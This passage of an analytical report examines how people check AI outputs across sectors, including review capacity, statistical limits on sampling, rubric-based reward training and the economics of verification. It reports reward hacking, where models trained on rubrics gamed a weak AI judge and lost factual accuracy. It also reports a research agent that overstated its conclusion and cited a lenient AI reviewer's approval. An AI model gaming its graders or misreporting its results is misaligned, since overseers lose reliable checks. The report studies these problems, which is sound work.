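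Suppose the volume of software changes doubles and the developers check the same number as before. The share checked falls to 30 percent, and the formula gives 14,600 remaining errors, more than three times as many as before, even though the AI and the reviewers are as good as they were.

Measuring volume is hard because people don't use everything AI produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in coding shrink before release because of human bottlenecks. According to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), they estimated that coding agents increased the lines of code developers wrote by 741 percent but the number of software releases by only 20 percent. Review that might seem to have nearly kept up with releases would therefore seem far behind if volume were measured in lines of code.

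### How teams check the agents they deploy

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build AI agents how they check the agents' work. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. The main survey results cover the 86 responses about agents that were in production or in a pilot. These agents were used in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

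Only 31 people answered the survey's question about methods of checking, and they could choose more than one. Of these, 23 (74 percent) chose human review, 52 percent chose AI judges and 42 percent chose rules. The paper's summary states that 74 percent "depend primarily on human evaluation", which is more than the answers support, because a team that ran automatic tests on every output and had somebody read a few each month would also count toward the 74 percent.

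Even if the 31 respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 55 to 88 percent. Only three more respondents used AI judges than used rules. About 39 percent of respondents combined an AI judge with human review, which works out to 12 of the 16 teams that used an AI judge.

Pan and colleagues did not break these answers down by sector, and most sectors would have had only a few, so the interviews are more useful for comparing sectors. Teams with coding agents could compile the code and run a test suite, so they could quickly find many mistakes and improve the agent. Another team's agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatments. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. The only outside feedback comes from later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approval.

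The insurance team checks responses without waiting for those consequences. An AI judge scores its confidence in each response, and the team sends experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This combination of routing and auditing can reveal how many errors a judge accepts, but the team's results are not public.

Teams also limited what their agents could do. In the survey, 68 percent of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so the agents could propose changes but not make them. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where automatic tests checked its changes. This is only one case, but it suggests that teams give agents more freedom where automatic checks are good.

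Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own. Two teams had spent months building expert-labeled data. Time saved is easier to measure, and 80 percent of survey respondents named higher productivity as a reason for using agents. A company can therefore know how many hours an agent saves without knowing how many of its answers are wrong.

The sample probably favors careful and successful teams. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at Berkeley, an online course and their own professional networks, and agents that teams had abandoned were unlikely to count as deployed. The agents are also more than a year old. The teams' best models at the time of the interviews included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, so current agents may well take many more steps on their own.

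### What an AI company can see in its logs

An AI company can observe how customers use its models without asking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, through which other businesses build Claude into their software. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending an email.

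| Type of tool call | Share of all calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Any other single sector | A few percent at most |
| From an agent with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| With a person involved in some way | 73% |
| Irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Anthropic did not publish the last three figures by sector, so the totals could hide large differences between sectors. For example, if a person were involved in 90 percent of the software calls, the total of 73 percent would imply only 56 percent for all other calls. The reverse would fit the total equally well.

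For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified the calls. When they checked its work by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But the figures cover only involvement that shows up in the traffic, so they exclude checks made elsewhere, such as a bank employee reading an agent's report before it goes to a customer.

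Human involvement is only a rough measure of checking. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports an earlier analysis in which 77 percent of companies' use of Claude followed automation patterns, where companies often delegated a full task. That figure and the 73 percent with a person involved can both be right, because someone can delegate a whole task and still approve the result.

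Counting tool calls also gives extra weight to long tasks. If a coding task takes 40 calls and a customer service task takes 5, equal numbers of calls would mean eight customer service tasks for every coding task. The figure for irreversible actions, one call in 125, can also be misread. An agent that made 124 searches and edits in every task and then emailed a customer would match that figure, even though every task ended with an irreversible action. When a chatbot answers a medical question without making a tool call, the answer isn't in the sample.

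Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

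Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and approving every step may not have caught many errors anyway. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks that need more correction. Neither rate measures how many errors users caught.

The API data is more worrying, because a person was involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Yet in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, says that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable there. People may check a finished compiler with tests instead of approving the hundreds of steps it took to write, but there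 is no test suite for an equally long legal analysis.

### What people ask for

Anthropic last updated its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, on June 26, 2026. In the newest report, Anthropic classifies conversations by their main output. The data covers ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code.

| Purpose | Most common outputs |
|---|---|
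| Work | Documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), emails (7%), analyses and summaries (6%) |
| Coursework | Documents and reports (21%), explanations (20%), educational materials (11%), academic papers (6%) |
| Personal | Explanations (25%), recommendations (22%) |

Code and other technical work make up only about a sixth of these conversations, while conversational answers and written documents account for about a third each. Software dominates the tool calls, however, so whether people seem to use AI mainly for structured or for open-ended work depends on the product.

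About 35 percent of the conversations are personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends, when people ask more about medicine, investments and emotional problems. An employer may review a report before it goes to a client, but usually only the user checks an answer about a rash or a pension. Studies of companies and workers leave out personal use, which includes some of the highest-stakes questions.

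Human attention also varies for the same kind of output. When people produce a blog post in a chat or in Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Some Claude Code users may read the finished post carefully, but the log doesn't record that.

Models also do most of the measuring in the Economic Index. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of task complexity, autonomy and success, all of which came from asking Claude questions about the transcripts. Claude therefore judges the success of its own work, and it has only the conversation to go on. A conversation about medication, for example, rarely includes what later happened to the patient.

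One company's traffic also doesn't represent the whole economy. In Anthropic's survey of its users, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics. That is similar to those fields' share of Claude use but far above their 4 percent share of US employment. A hospital that uses another company's model does not appear in the data. Axios also points out that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary.

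### Is review keeping up?

Software has by far the most detailed records of checking over time. AI output there is growing fast. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

The best evidence on whether review has kept up is a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, summarized in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). They compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents, using records from 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers that cover January 2021 to August 2026.

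| After adopting coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Proposed changes | +35.7% |
| Time from proposal to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

At these firms, review work grew about as fast as the amount of code, and changes waited longer for approval. The number of reported bugs did not rise measurably. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams faced with a lot of AI code approve it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

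This result may not hold for all software. Woodruff notes that firms that pay for a service to analyze their engineering work may be more disciplined than others. A count of bug reports also doesn't measure outages, and it omits bugs that nobody has found yet.

In public projects the trend is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues found that the direction of the trends depended on which of several equally defensible analyses they used. If researchers can't determine the direction of a trend where every comment is public and dated, they will have much more trouble in law or medicine, where most records are confidential.

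Work at Anthropic may show where other companies are heading. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half of their working week, and checking it would take longer. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. These figures show how little time people have for each output, but they don't measure how many errors get through.

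Outside software, most of the evidence comes from interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered about 300 uses of AI, and the obstacle people mentioned most often was the volume of output they had to check (49 mentions). The need for expert checks and testing got 42 mentions, and regulation only 4. In 5 percent of the uses, checking canceled out the time AI had saved.

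Managers at one company had hoped that AI would let them avoid 90 percent of their planned hiring of application processors. But existing staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking some applications, although two minutes were supposed to be enough after automation. The staff may have been protecting their jobs, or the longer check may have caught errors that a two-minute check would miss. Managers can't tell which from the time spent alone, but they could by counting the errors found in the extra minutes.

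TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* notes that the study left out companies that had tried Claude and stopped using it. If some of them stopped because checking took too long, the 5 percent figure is too low.

### Surveys, incident reports and audits

Logs and interviews with companies supply only parts of the four-part measure. Three other methods can fill some of the gaps.

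| Method | What it can measure | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Worker surveys | How often people say they check | People misjudge or flatter themselves, and heavy users are more likely to answer |
| Incident databases | What kinds of failure occur, and how they got past the checks | They contain only failures that somebody noticed, traced to AI and reported |
| Random audits | The error rate, the share of errors caught and the residual rate | The experts make mistakes, and careful organizations are more likely to take part |

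**Worker surveys** can reveal checks that don't appear in an AI company's logs, such as a lawyer looking up a case in a database. But people can't report the errors they missed. Many of the surveys also come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, such as Sonar, which surveyed developers. Glean, which sells AI software for the workplace, reports that 41 percent of workers pass on AI outputs they can't explain. This figure doesn't measure how much work goes unchecked, because a worker can test a spreadsheet formula on known figures without being able to explain it, or explain a paragraph without having checked its facts.

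Anthropic's survey is unusual because the company could link about 9,700 users' answers to samples of their sessions. Respondents' estimates of how much of their work AI could do were consistently higher than the share of their occupation's tasks recorded in Claude's logs. Anthropic's explanation is that most respondents use AI more than others in their occupation, and that nobody does every task their occupation includes. A survey about checking could have the same bias, since people who use AI all day may have very different checking habits from colleagues who try it once a month.

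Logs and surveys can also give different pictures of the same profession. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions, while scientists in a survey considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results. Measuring checking only on the most common task could miss the errors that matter most to the science.

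**Incident databases** collect reports of AI failures. They help explain how an error got past each check, which a percentage can't do. But, like a count of bad court filings, they can't provide an error rate, and they miss some failures. The man who ate sodium bromide told his doctors about ChatGPT, and they wrote up the case. If he hadn't told them, his records would show a poisoning with no link to AI.

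The chance that a failure becomes public also differs by sector. Court filings are usually public, but a software company can fix a bug without telling anyone, and privacy rules protect most medical records. So the sector with the most known incidents may not have the most errors.

**Random audits** come closest to the direct measure. A hospital could save a random sample of 400 AI drafts, let its doctors edit and send them as usual, and then have experts check both the original and sent versions. If the experts found an error in 40 of the drafts and 28 of those errors remained in the sent versions, the doctors caught 30 percent of the errors and the residual error rate was 7 percent. To measure harm as well, the experts would have to judge what each of the 28 errors could do to a patient, or follow the patients to see what happened.

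The audit takes a lot of expert time, especially when errors are rare, because the sample then has to be larger. The experts also miss errors, as did the specialists who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues. Doctors who know about the audit may take more care while it lasts. The hospital also has to allow the audit, and it has little reason to do so if it suspects the result will be bad.

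Unlike such an audit, most published tests measure errors in AI outputs but not whether users catch them. In the European broadcasters' study of AI assistants, for example, journalists assessed the answers directly, so the results don't show whether readers open the sources and notice the mistakes. The insurance team described by Pan and colleagues comes closer to an audit because it randomly checks outputs that people would otherwise never see. Companies that do this have the most useful data on residual errors, but they seldom publish it.

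### Which comparisons the data permit

In the interviews, coding teams can check outputs quickly with a compiler and tests, while the insurance team has to wait for outcomes or ask experts. Twenty interviews are enough to establish that this difference exists, but not to measure how common it is or how many errors go undetected as a result.

Anthropic's data can be used to compare volumes within its own traffic, as long as the unit stays the same. Software accounts for far more tool calls than any other sector, and explanations and documents far outnumber code in chats. Adding the two counts together would treat one file edit as equal to a whole conversation about a tax return.

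The growth of checking and of output can be compared only in software, where Chen and Stratton found that code review grew about as fast as code at the firms they studied. Without similar records from law firms and hospitals, nobody can tell whether checking keeps pace better in software than in law or medicine.

The data is not enough to rank sectors by the share of outputs that people check. A person was involved in 73 percent of Anthropic's tool calls, and 74 percent of Pan and colleagues' respondents used human review. These figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of 31 survey answers. Neither is broken down by sector.

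Comparing the shares of errors caught would be even more misleading, because the difference may reflect the choice of errors more than the quality of the checks. AI-written tests detected 14 percent of the faults in one experiment on code, where the researchers had picked faults that were hard to find. Doctors dealt with about a third of the flawed drafts in a medical experiment, where the researchers had written the errors themselves.

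## Technical reasons why open-ended work is harder to check

People commonly give three technical explanations for why AI outputs are harder to check in open-ended work than in structured tasks. Open-ended work may have no oracle, meaning no way to determine the right output. Its worst errors may be so rare that finding them requires checking more cases than is practical. Developers may also train models mainly on tasks that a program can score, which would leave the models weaker at other tasks.

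### When nobody knows the right answer

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that software testing normally assumes an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and that many programs don't have one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if checking an output would take an extraordinary amount of time. Often there is no oracle because people wrote the program to find an answer they didn't know. For example, engineers use a program to calculate how far a new bridge will sway in a storm because they don't already know.

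Weyuker also wrote that testers can instead compare the program with a second one written independently by someone else, run it on simple inputs with known answers (such as a bridge on a day without wind), or accept results that look plausible.

Common ways of checking AI outputs are less reliable for open-ended work. A second model can answer the same question, but models often make the same mistakes. A model can be tested on exam questions with an answer key, but one that passes may still fail on a real client's case. Plausibility is an especially poor guide for language models. Any engineer would reject a program's prediction that a bridge will sway 40 kilometers, but an invented court case looks much like a real one.

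If the missing oracle is the main difficulty, how easy an output is to check should not depend on whether it is code or prose. The bridge program's output is hard to check even though the program is code, and a letter stating a customer's bank balance is easy to check. A reliable check without an oracle should also take about as much effort as doing the work again.

### Two research questions that agents failed to answer

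Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such work by having an agent try to answer the main question from each of two AI research papers that were not yet public. They then asked researchers who had written the original paper to grade the result like a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

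The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors for experiments. They completed the engineering with almost no help, including searching the literature, repairing crashed machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing full papers. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. In the detection project, the agent tried several signals without success and concluded that no signal of that type would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had supplied code to reproduce its results, so an automatic check of the numbers might well have passed even though the agent drew the wrong conclusion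 from them.

The graders were confident in their verdicts, so the work could be checked. But they had spent months on the same questions, which gave them something like Weyuker's second program to compare with the agent's paper. Nobody can check a paper this way if its question hasn't been studied before, and the method takes so much work that the researchers could cover only two papers.

Ordinary peer review takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

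AI reviewers gave mixed results. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. This suggests that models can judge research better than they can do it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also never have accepted one. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

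Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. When the team repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They have not yet tested the strongest models, which may do better.

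### How many correct answers show that errors are rare?

Even when reviewers can judge every output, they may not be able to judge enough of them. Imagine a hospital that wants to be sure that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its chatbot's answers are dangerous. Its doctors check *n* answers chosen independently at random and find nothing dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of this result is

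(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The hospital can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. At the limit, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the highest error rate still compatible with the result is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 answers without an error, the true error rate could therefore still be 1 percent.

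| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | At one second each | At ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 1 minute | 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 8 hours | 5,000 hours |

A program that runs one test per second can finish the checks in the bottom row overnight, while a doctor who needs ten minutes per answer would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

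The table is optimistic because it assumes that the doctors find no dangerous answers and that they don't miss any. If they found one, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the hospital would need about 47,000 answers instead of 30,000. If they caught only a third of the dangerous answers, as in the study of drafted replies to patients, the hospital would need three times as many answers, or 90,000, even if the doctors found no errors. The answers also have to be independent, because 30,000 answers to rewordings of the same hundred questions would reveal little about other questions.

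The result applies only to one model and one mix of questions. A new model can fail on questions that the old one answered correctly, so the hospital can't reuse its earlier count. The same problem arises if the hospital opens the chatbot to parents of small children, whose questions were rare in the original sample. Ten full-time doctors would need about three months to check 30,000 answers, so they would never finish a check if the hospital changed the model every two months.

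Programmers also have to repeat their checks when they change their code, but a test stores the expected result, so a computer can rerun all 30,000 tests by the next morning. A doctor's verdict applies to a particular answer, so when the new model gives a different one, somebody has to read it. A rubric is partly reusable because the criteria stay the same, but a judge has to apply them to each new answer and may make mistakes.

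If this explanation is right, checking should be hard wherever errors must be rare and each check is slow, whether or not the task is open-ended. The Swedish mammography trial is consistent with this, since it needed a huge sample and a long wait to answer a purely factual question. Holiday suggestions are much more open-ended, but a travel company that tolerates one bad suggestion in 20 could test its chatbot by checking 60 suggestions.

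Code can also be hard to check. A program that passes 30,000 random tests may still fail against an attacker who searches for the one input that breaks it.

### Why training favors tasks with an automatic check

Checks also affect how good the outputs are in the first place. Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is because a program that checks answers can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its more successful attempts more likely.

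For example, a model might write 16 answers to a mathematics problem. A program compares each with the answer key and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then uses

advantage = the answer's reward − the group's average reward.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25. The right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers can repeat this on a huge number of problems without anyone reading an answer.

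If Wei's law is right, models should make the most mistakes on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to detect. Wei's evidence is that most of the benchmarks people have proposed are easy to check, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without an easy check are less likely to become popular, so few benchmarks could show that the law is wrong.

Other evidence is consistent with the law. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that is rewarded for writing proofs that a computer can check without human help. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering, where a program often visibly works or fails, and poor at judging whether their evidence was strong enough. Wing VC also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as confident about coding but less sure about tasks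 such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

But AI agents can fall far short even when they have a measurable score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Part of the reason may be that the experiments were slow and expensive, whereas Wei's conditions include a check that takes seconds.

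### Rubrics as a substitute for an answer key

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers have started to use rubrics as rewards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. An AI judge then assesses each answer. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

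An answer key is the special case with one criterion.

A patient on the blood thinner warfarin might ask about painkillers. A rubric for the answer might give a weight of 1.0 to warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, 0.9 to not telling the patient to stop taking warfarin, 0.7 to suggesting that they ask a pharmacist, and 0.3 to explaining the interaction. An answer that does everything except suggest asking a pharmacist scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

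The best version raised scores on HealthBench by up to 31 percent compared with training on an AI judge's overall score. In a smaller test, a model trained with a judge alone scored 23.9 percent. The score rose to about 32 percent when the judge had either a reference answer or a rubric written without one, and to 35.9 percent when it had rubrics based on reference answers. Physicians' rubrics produced a similar score of 34.8 percent. The method therefore works best when someone has already supplied a good answer.

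Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in the final test, so some of the gain from training with rubrics may come from learning what that judge rewards. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because results also improved on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction, using a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. The copy compared stories in pairs, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time.

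In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to research plans. They extracted goals and rubrics from published papers, because running the experiments in every plan would be too slow and expensive. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 percent of the goals. But the experts judged only the plans, and a good plan can still lead to a failed experiment.

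Rubrics can help with long reports too. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives an agent credit for individual steps of its research, and brought a small model's average performance close to that of the leading commercial models it tested. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining automatic rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

So reinforcement learning works on open-ended tasks, at least to some extent. These results don't show that it works as well as it does in mathematics, because most of the models were small and had plenty of room to improve. The model that Goel and colleagues trained, for example, still performed worse than GPT-5. Motwani and colleagues say that the performance gap between open-ended and easily checked tasks has widened.

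### When training makes the output harder to check

A model can also learn to satisfy the rubric without writing better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, more and more of the apparent progress was false. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini often credited a criterion that required two things when the answer met only one of them. *MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar problem in medical tasks, where judges gave high scores for criteria even though the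 required information or action was missing from the answer.

Even with the better judge, the rubrics caused problems. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

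A likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for being accurate or leaving something out. A rubric writer can fairly easily list what an answer about warfarin should mention, but not every false or misleading statement it might contain. The trained models wrote longer answers with more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

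Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they had no human judgments of which answers were better overall. The problem may be partly fixable. Goel and colleagues noticed the same growth in length early on and set a strict limit, and their experts preferred the resulting plans. But a company that trains a chatbot on a rubric shouldn't rely on the same rubric to check the chatbot's answers, because the chatbot has learned to pass it. Longer answers also give human reviewers more to read.

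### Can people break open-ended work into checkable parts?

There is a good case against all three explanations. Software can split a legal memo into claims and check each one, so a reviewer doesn't have to judge it as a whole. Peng and colleagues found that AI judges already match human annotators on clear yes-or-no criteria. AI can also find errors that people miss, as it did for the specialists who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues. If AI checkers keep getting better and cheaper, they might do in seconds a check that takes a doctor ten minutes today.

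Some methods don't need an outside checker. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write many answers, then picked the one where the model was least uncertain about its words near the end. Across mathematics, reasoning and coding tests, this did about as well as choosing the most common answer, but it can't find a right answer if every attempt is wrong. For problems where the model keeps failing, they add guidance such as an expert rubric. This improved answers to hard medical questions by up to 26.5 percent, but someone has to write the rubric first.

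Errors matter just as much when the work is split into separate claims. If a memo contains 40 claims and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong after checking, about a third of memos will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). To keep that share below 1 percent, the error rate per claim would have to be about 1 in 4,000. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate would take 12,000 claims without an error. That is the number of claims in 300 memos, and checking 300 whole memos without finding an error would demonstrate the same thing. Splitting helps because a machine can check many of the claims quickly.

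Some parts of open-ended work are harder to split off and check separately, for example when a small company asks whether to sue a supplier over a late delivery, or when a patient on warfarin asks for a painkiller.

| Part of the task | Lawsuit | Painkiller | What a check can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | Do the cited cases exist? | Is the dose within the normal range? | Databases |
| Missing facts | Is there a ruling that went the other way? | Does the patient have a stomach ulcer? | More searches and questions |
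| Prediction | Will the court find the delay unreasonable? | Will this patient bleed? | The ruling or the outcome |
| Trade-off | Is winning worth losing the supplier? | Is less pain worth a higher risk? | The wishes of the client or patient |

Databases and AI checkers can check most of the stated facts. Better models should also help find missing facts, because they can search more thoroughly and ask better questions. A standard question about ulcers may be enough for a routine prescription, but nobody has a complete list of what to ask in an unusual case.

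Predictions are hard to check individually but easier to check in bulk. If a model gives each of 100 lawsuits a 70 percent chance of success, about 70 should succeed. A law firm could test the model this way, but it would have to wait for the rulings, and cases that settle would never produce one. The firm still couldn't tell from the result whether the advice to a particular client was right.

A memo can also get every fact right and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the agent did in the detection project. A good AI reviewer may notice this kind of reasoning error. The agent's own reviewer did object that six failed signals were not enough to prove the point. But it presented the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them as about equally important. Somebody still had to recognize that this error ruined the paper.

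Some trade-offs in law and medicine depend on what the client or patient wants, so better models can't settle them with more legal or medical knowledge. Two patients with identical records may reasonably make different choices about a treatment that relieves pain but can cause bleeding, because one is in too much pain to sleep and the other has seen a relative die of a hemorrhage. A checker can confirm that the chatbot explained the risks correctly and asked what mattered to the patient, but has no independent source for the right choice.

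## Costs, incentives and liability

Even when a good check exists, a company has to decide whether it is worth paying for. Suppose 5 percent of an AI system's answers are wrong and a check would catch 80 percent of those. The check pays for itself if

error rate × share caught × loss per error > cost of the check.

Checking is worth up to $0.80 per answer if each wrong answer costs the company $20, and up to $400 if each one costs $10,000. A reviewer who costs $240 an hour could therefore spend up to 12 seconds reading each answer in the first case and up to 100 minutes in the second.

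On cost alone, high-stakes work should get more checking than low-stakes work. But the loss often falls on someone other than the company doing the checking. If the company bears only a tenth of the $10,000, the check is worth $40 to it, which pays for ten minutes of the reviewer's time, even though the check prevents $400 of harm.

Better AI also makes each check worth less. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, a check that catches 80 percent of $10,000 errors is worth only $40 per answer, even to a company that bears the whole loss. A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. At the original error rate, 1 percent of answers are still wrong after the first check, so a second check that catches 80 percent of those errors is worth $80.

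False rejects add to the cost of checking. If a check rejects 5 percent of correct answers and redoing each one costs $10, that adds about $0.48 per answer checked. This hardly matters when an error costs $10,000, but when an error costs $20, it cancels more than half of the $0.80 that checking is worth.

### When skipping the check is profitable

Suppose using AI for a task saves a company $250 per output. As before, 5 percent of outputs are wrong, each error costs $10,000, and a check catches 80 percent of errors. The check costs $100.

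| Gain or loss per output | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a check | −$250 | +$200 |
| AI with a check | +$50 | +$140 |
| No AI | $0 | $0 |

The first column also shows the result for society as a whole. A company that bears a tenth of the loss makes the most money by skipping the check, and each output then leaves society $250 worse off. The company would start checking if it had to bear more than a quarter of the loss.

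Employees can face the same problem. Fahn and Li argue that managers reward visible output, such as reports and slides, which AI makes easy to produce. Checking takes time and nobody sees it, so employees do too little of it. Fahn and Li suggest promoting people for catching subtle errors, and writing specifications and tests before the AI starts work. They expect companies that do neither to break jobs into standardized pieces that are easy to measure but leave little room for judgment.

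### A model of two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost to automate is

*c*<sub>A</sub> = *H* / [*K* × (*A* + *P*)],

where *H* measures the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is private data. The cost falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

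*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the feedback delay and *S* is the expert's experience.

Feedback takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. This delay matters even if an expert needs only ten minutes to read the output, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. The delay is less of a burden for experienced reviewers, who can often foresee the outcome.

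Companies automate a task when the cost of automating it, *c*<sub>A</sub>, is below the human wage. They can afford to verify the output when the cost of checking it, *c*<sub>H</sub>, is below a budget *B*, the most that anyone will pay for the check. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | A function with good tests |
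| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | A long-term business strategy |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Settling a family feud |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the first zone. The size of the possible loss affects only the budget, *B*, and isn't part of the formula for *c*<sub>H</sub>. In the earlier example, *B* would be $400 for a company that bears the whole $10,000 loss and $40 for one that bears a tenth of it, so the same task can be in the safe zone for one company and the risk zone for another.

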